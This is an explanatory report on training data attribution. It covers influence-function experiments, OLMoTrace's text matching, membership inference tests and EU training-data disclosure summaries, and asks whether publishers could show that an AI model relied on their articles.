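In results from Kachler and colleagues, gradient methods differed widely at finding 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the gradient methods LESS and DataInf scored 0.659 and 0.152, while keyword search scored 0.292. Their own contribution is a small program that imitates gradient rankings and runs up to 35 times as fast, but its rankings can't be more accurate than those of the method it imitates.

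### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Dai and colleagues removed text from the main training corpus, as did Sindlinger and colleagues. Other researchers have tried deleting fine-tuning data, the much smaller set of sample conversations that turns a trained model into an assistant, but this has worked badly.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether four open models would decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that seemed to encourage or discourage this behavior, then changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and retrained the models. Deleting the chosen examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects and sometimes moved the behavior in the wrong direction.

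Rewriting the examples did work. Luo and colleagues kept each question but replaced its answer with either a refusal or a compliant answer. This changed the models' behavior in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did.

They repeated the experiment on one of the models, using refusals of harmful requests. These are its scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which the unmodified model scored 0.841. The middle column is for examples that influence functions had identified as encouraging refusal.

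| Change to the examples | Chosen by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the chosen examples did no more harm than deleting random ones, and counting them twice did not make the model safer, so the attribution scores failed to predict these effects. Rewriting the chosen examples to comply caused a very large drop on this test, twice the drop from rewriting random ones. On another safety test, the choice of examples hardly mattered, as the score fell from 0.792 to 0.334 with the chosen examples and to 0.346 with random ones.

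Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that influence functions find useful places to intervene. They may be right, but a publisher can't use this result to show that a model relied on its articles. As with the altered astronomy page, the model's response to new text doesn't measure what it had learned from the original. Testing reliance requires deleting text, and here deletion showed little reliance.

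In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported similar results for other habits that models can pick up in fine-tuning (*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*). They tried many standard attribution methods, removed the data associated with each habit and retrained. For most habits, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid, this made little difference.

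These results are compatible with those of Dai and colleagues, who also removed about 2.5% of their data. They trained their models from scratch, so the models could learn grammar only from that corpus. A model that is about to be fine-tuned has already been trained on a huge amount of text, including many bold headings and balanced arguments. Even with a perfect list of the fine-tuning examples that encourage a habit, deleting them might not remove the habit.

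Methods that trace the whole training run have done better, but on an easier test. Deng and colleagues checked their scores against the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step while keeping everything else the same. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried and 0.28 at the highest, even after they matched the formula to the training algorithm. Most of the remaining error came from assuming that the effect of each change is linear. They also derived a way to estimate the size of the error for each example without retraining. In their tests, the correlation between these estimates and the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A developer who publishes influence scores could use the estimates to flag the least reliable scores.

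### What the scores are good for

These methods look best when compared with picking sentences from the corpus at random. Suppose 100 sentences out of 5 million state a fact. Ten random sentences would include one of them about once in 5,000 attempts. At Sindlinger and colleagues' rate of 26%, the top ten would include two or three, about 13,000 times as many as expected by chance. In most of their grammar tests, the filtered sentences also had higher average scores than the rest of the corpus. Berdoz and colleagues found that every method they tested picked out passages with more effect on the model's output than random ones. Keyword search also passed that test, so it is easy to pass.

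Training data attribution is good enough for listing candidate passages for someone to check. An engineer who wants to know why a model gives a strange answer can read the top 100 passages and ignore the irrelevant ones. A linguist can use attribution scores to form a theory of how models learn a rule, then retrain a model to test it. A developer can use the scores to look for bad data, though the benefits may be modest. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* reports that removing examples with harmful scores raised accuracy by 1.5% after retraining.

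*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves the choice of data for the next model. It also cautions that the examples that have influenced a model most aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

The evidence doesn't support using the scores to divide payments among publishers or to blame a site for a false answer. Those uses need individual scores to be accurate, because nobody is there to discard irrelevant results. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. A low score is also poor evidence that a site had no influence, because the site may have been left out of the sample, or another method might have ranked it near the top.

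To check whether a model relied on a particular newspaper, a developer could use the scores to decide which answers to examine, then retrain the model without the newspaper's articles. This is practical for models of the size used in these experiments, but retraining a large commercial assistant even once would be extremely expensive. None of these studies tested attribution on a model of that kind.

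## Matching answers to training text, and what disclosed corpora show

One way to connect an answer with training text is to search the corpus for the answer's own words. This takes less computation than methods that use gradients or retraining, but it requires access to the corpus, which the largest AI companies keep secret. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace highlights word sequences in an OLMo answer that also appear in that data.

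### How OLMoTrace works

One of these models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, has 3.2 billion documents in its training data, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches them quickly using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "mow high" are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the part it has to search.

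OLMoTrace then works in four steps:

1. For each starting point in the answer, find the longest sequence that also appears in the corpus. The program looks up the whole rest of the answer, which is hardly ever there, and checks the entries just before and after the place where it would be. One of those two shares the longest beginning with it.
2. Drop every match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't continue into the next sentence.
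3. Keep the rarest matches, one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
4. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match, merge overlapping matches into one highlight, and use keyword search to rank the documents by relevance to the question and answer.

The program measures a match's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus score 10⁻⁸, while two that each occur once in a million score 10⁻¹², so the shorter match counts as rarer. Because this method treats tokens as independent, a stock phrase made of unusual words counts as rare even if it appears on thousands of pages.

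In a test on 98 answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer. For an answer of that length, it keeps 23 matches, or all of them if there are fewer, whether the model copied most of the answer or none of it, so the amount of highlighting is a poor measure of copying.

A highlight can also be longer than any real match. Suppose an answer includes "mow high to shade out the weeds". One training document contains "mow high to shade the soil" and another contains "shade out the weeds". The two matches overlap at "shade", so if both pass the rarity filter, OLMoTrace highlights the whole phrase, although no document contains it.

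### What a match means

A match shows that the words were in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to conclude that a matching document caused the answer, or to treat it as supporting evidence or a citation. They assume that documents with matching words are likely to be influential, but they don't test this. When they had GPT-4o grade the top five documents for each answer, it rated only 55% of them relevant.

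Other researchers have claimed more for the tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, says OLMoTrace allows "identification and attribution of memorised content". One match in its example is "Born on March 30, 1968, in", from a biography of the singer Celine Dion. Many biographies probably contain those words, and the model could have learned the date from any of them.

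A search for exact words also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after someone had renamed its variables. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many programs share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. It did better than the rival at 7 tokens, because such a short passage rarely includes a renamed variable.

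### How much would match anyway?

Suppose an auditor checks 200 sentences from AI answers about lawns and finds that 60 of them, or 30%, share at least eight consecutive words with the training corpus. The auditor then checks 200 sentences that gardeners wrote about lawns after the developer collected the corpus, and 50 of them, or 25%, also match. Most of the 30% is therefore what anyone would expect from writing about lawns, and isn't evidence that the model copied.

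The remaining gap of five points has a margin of error of about nine points, so it could be chance. If a larger sample confirmed it, the auditor could estimate the share of copied sentences, c, by assuming that the model writes all its other sentences the way gardeners do:

0.30 = c + (1 − c) × 0.25

This gives c = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 7%. Even that could be too high, because a model that uses more stock phrases would match more often without copying any particular page.

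Liu, Blanton and colleagues tested the speed of OLMoTrace and the relevance of the documents it returns, but they did not run human writing through it for comparison. Other studies have compared model output with human writing, and their results depend heavily on which human writing they use.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) compared text from the Pythia models with the Pile, their training corpus, and used two sets of human text as baselines. The models' text looked more original than the first set, which was held out of the training data. However, a quarter of that set shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training data, which suggests that copies had slipped in. The models' text was less original than the second set, written after the Pile's cutoff date, for sequences of more than four tokens.

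Even a long match doesn't necessarily identify a source. One of the Pythia models produced a 64-token sequence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) gave models the same writing tasks as people and looked for 50-character strings that were already on the web. For stories and explanations, a larger share of the models' text matched than of the people's text. The most extreme overlaps came from people, though, and the study attributes these to plagiarism.

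A test of whether a model copies a particular writer should use that writer's other work as the baseline. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), two sets of reviews by the same people had 58 exact matches, although they were about different things. Imitations by Claude Opus had 11 to 17 matches with the real reviews, and DeepSeek's had 34 to 47. Finding 40 matches between an AI review and a critic's old column would therefore not be enough to show copying, because the critic's own next column could easily have more.

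### Was a document in the training data?

Text matching requires access to the corpus. Without it, a publisher can try membership inference, which uses a model's behavior on a document to infer whether the model trained on it. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the document, which is low when the model predicts the words well, perhaps because it trained on them. But a model can also predict clichés well in a document it never trained on, so the test needs a known false-positive rate, the share of documents outside the training data that it wrongly flags.

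*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging these tests at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less, and finds that most earlier tests do poorly by that standard. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 articles, the model trained on 1,000 of them, and the test flags 5% of those 1,000.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
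|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 90 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 9 | 15% |

A false-positive rate of 1% means the test wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,000 articles the model never read. The newspaper needs to know what share of all flagged articles were wrongly flagged, which is the false discovery rate in the last column. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, propose an addition to existing tests that limits this rate.

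*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes a more basic objection. To convince a judge, a publisher has to show how often the test would give a positive result for a developer who had not used the document. That depends on how the model would respond to the same document if it had never trained on it, and the publisher can't retrain the model to find out. Newer articles, which the model can't have read, are an unreliable substitute because they describe newer events and may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone.

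The paper accepts three kinds of evidence. One is a random canary. Before publishing a page, a gardening site could pick one of 1,000 nonsense phrases at random and hide it there. Later it measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never trained on the page or a copy of it, the chosen phrase is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss, so the chance of a false accusation is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the site accepts any of the k lowest places among N phrases:

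false-positive rate = k / N

The second is a watermark, a hidden random pattern in the published text that the site can later test for. The third is data extraction, getting the model to reproduce a long passage that it would be very unlikely to write if it hadn't trained on it. Canaries and watermarks only work if they are in place before the developer collects the page. A site also needs the model's word probabilities to measure the model's loss, and a developer's filters might remove a nonsense phrase.

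Copies also make membership inference tests less reliable. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag documents that merely resemble something in the training data. They imagine a court case in which an auditor presents such a test and the developer discredits it by showing how often it fails on similar documents. This defence would work especially well against newspapers, because many of them rewrite the same agency reports.

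### Which sites are in a corpus?

When a developer publishes its corpus, anyone can count how much of it comes from each site. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) did this for C4, a widely used collection of English web pages. Google Patents contributed the most tokens, and Wikipedia and several newspapers were also near the top. The study's figures for military websites show that the comparison depends on the unit counted.

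| Military sites in C4 | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58,394 | 33.9 million | 580 |
| United Kingdom | 2,873 | 1.2 million | 426 |

The American sites have 20 times as many pages as the British ones, but 28 times as many tokens.

The gap between counting words and counting documents can be much larger across types of source. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) found that some of its datasets had very many words in relatively few documents. Source code made up 40% of the words in its curated data, and law and administration another 20%. Ranking the types of source by number of documents could have given a very different order.

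Researchers sometimes confuse tokens with documents. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes its website charts as token counts, but reports that arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, supplied over 12% of the documents in the RedPajama corpus. Scientific papers are much longer than most web pages, so 12% of tokens would be a far smaller share of documents.

### The EU's training-data summaries

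The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), companies that crawled the web must list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

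*Organize the Web* (2025) counted about 14.7 million domains in a sample from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. If the full list covered ten percent of those domains, it would have nearly 1.5 million names. Most would be small sites, since only 18,500 of the domains in the sample had more than 1,000 documents.

Even a complete list would not give any site's share of the corpus. Open Future (2024), a European policy organisation, had asked for a list with weights, but the template asks only for names. It also leaves several things open or out:

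- Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear how to measure size, or whether to rank text, images and video separately. In a single ranking by file size, a video site could push out every newspaper.
- The list covers only what the company crawled or had someone crawl for it. Pages that arrived through Common Crawl don't count, because the template treats it as a public dataset.
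- For content licensed from publishers, companies only have to disclose that they have such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
- The middle option for the amount of text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one corpus could be 10,000 times the size of another in the same range.

Companies were slow to publish even these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. On August 2, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

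By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked a required summary. One summary can cover a whole family of models, so we can't conclude that 80 out of 126 models, or 63%, had one.

The new summaries contain little about individual sites. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published a month later, lists categories such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites" where the template asks for domain names. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists four sectors: educational, government, legal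 and research.

OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source but doesn't say which of Common Crawl's periodic archives it used. If OpenAI disclosed that, a newspaper could count its own pages in those archives, but it still couldn't tell how many of them OpenAI kept.

The lab's grades are useful for comparing how well companies filled in the template, but they don't measure how much outsiders know about a corpus. Bria, an image company, got good grades partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

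### From a share of the corpus to a share of influence

Suppose a developer collects 100 billion tokens from a forum, a newspaper and an encyclopedia. Filtering and removing duplicates leaves 20 billion of the forum's 60 billion tokens, 20 billion of the newspaper's 30 billion, and all 10 billion from the encyclopedia. The developer then trains the model on the encyclopedia four times and on the rest of the remaining text once.

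| Share of | Forum | Newspaper | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collected | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Text kept | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Text the model reads in training | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The last row comes from this formula:

share of reading = Tᵢfᵢrᵢ / Σ Tⱼfⱼrⱼ

T is the number of tokens collected from a source, f is the fraction kept, and r is the number of times the model trains on the kept tokens. The forum's share could accurately be given as 60% of the text collected or 25% of the text used in training, counting repeats. An EU summary would not reveal either figure.

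Developers do make such changes. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that filtering removed most of the short documents from its web data. *Organize the Web* sorts pages into categories so that developers can change how much of each they train a model on. Published counts can also omit repeated sources. OLMo's developers trained it on a second, smaller collection after the main one, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues did not count sources in the second that were already in the main one.

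A source's share of the training text still doesn't measure its influence, because some text matters far more than its length suggests. The sample conversations and other data used to turn OLMo into an assistant contain 1.6 billion tokens, only 0.03% of the total. Yet when OLMo solved a math competition problem, OLMoTrace matched a line of its calculation to that data.

A site can also influence a model indirectly. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had generated. If one of those models learned a fact from a newspaper and repeated it in that text, GPT-6 Astra could learn the fact even if the newspaper's share of its training corpus was zero.

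A source with a tiny share of the corpus can matter as much as one with a large share if no other source has the same information. A local newspaper with 100 million tokens makes up only 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, but it might be the only source for most of the model's information about the town it covers.
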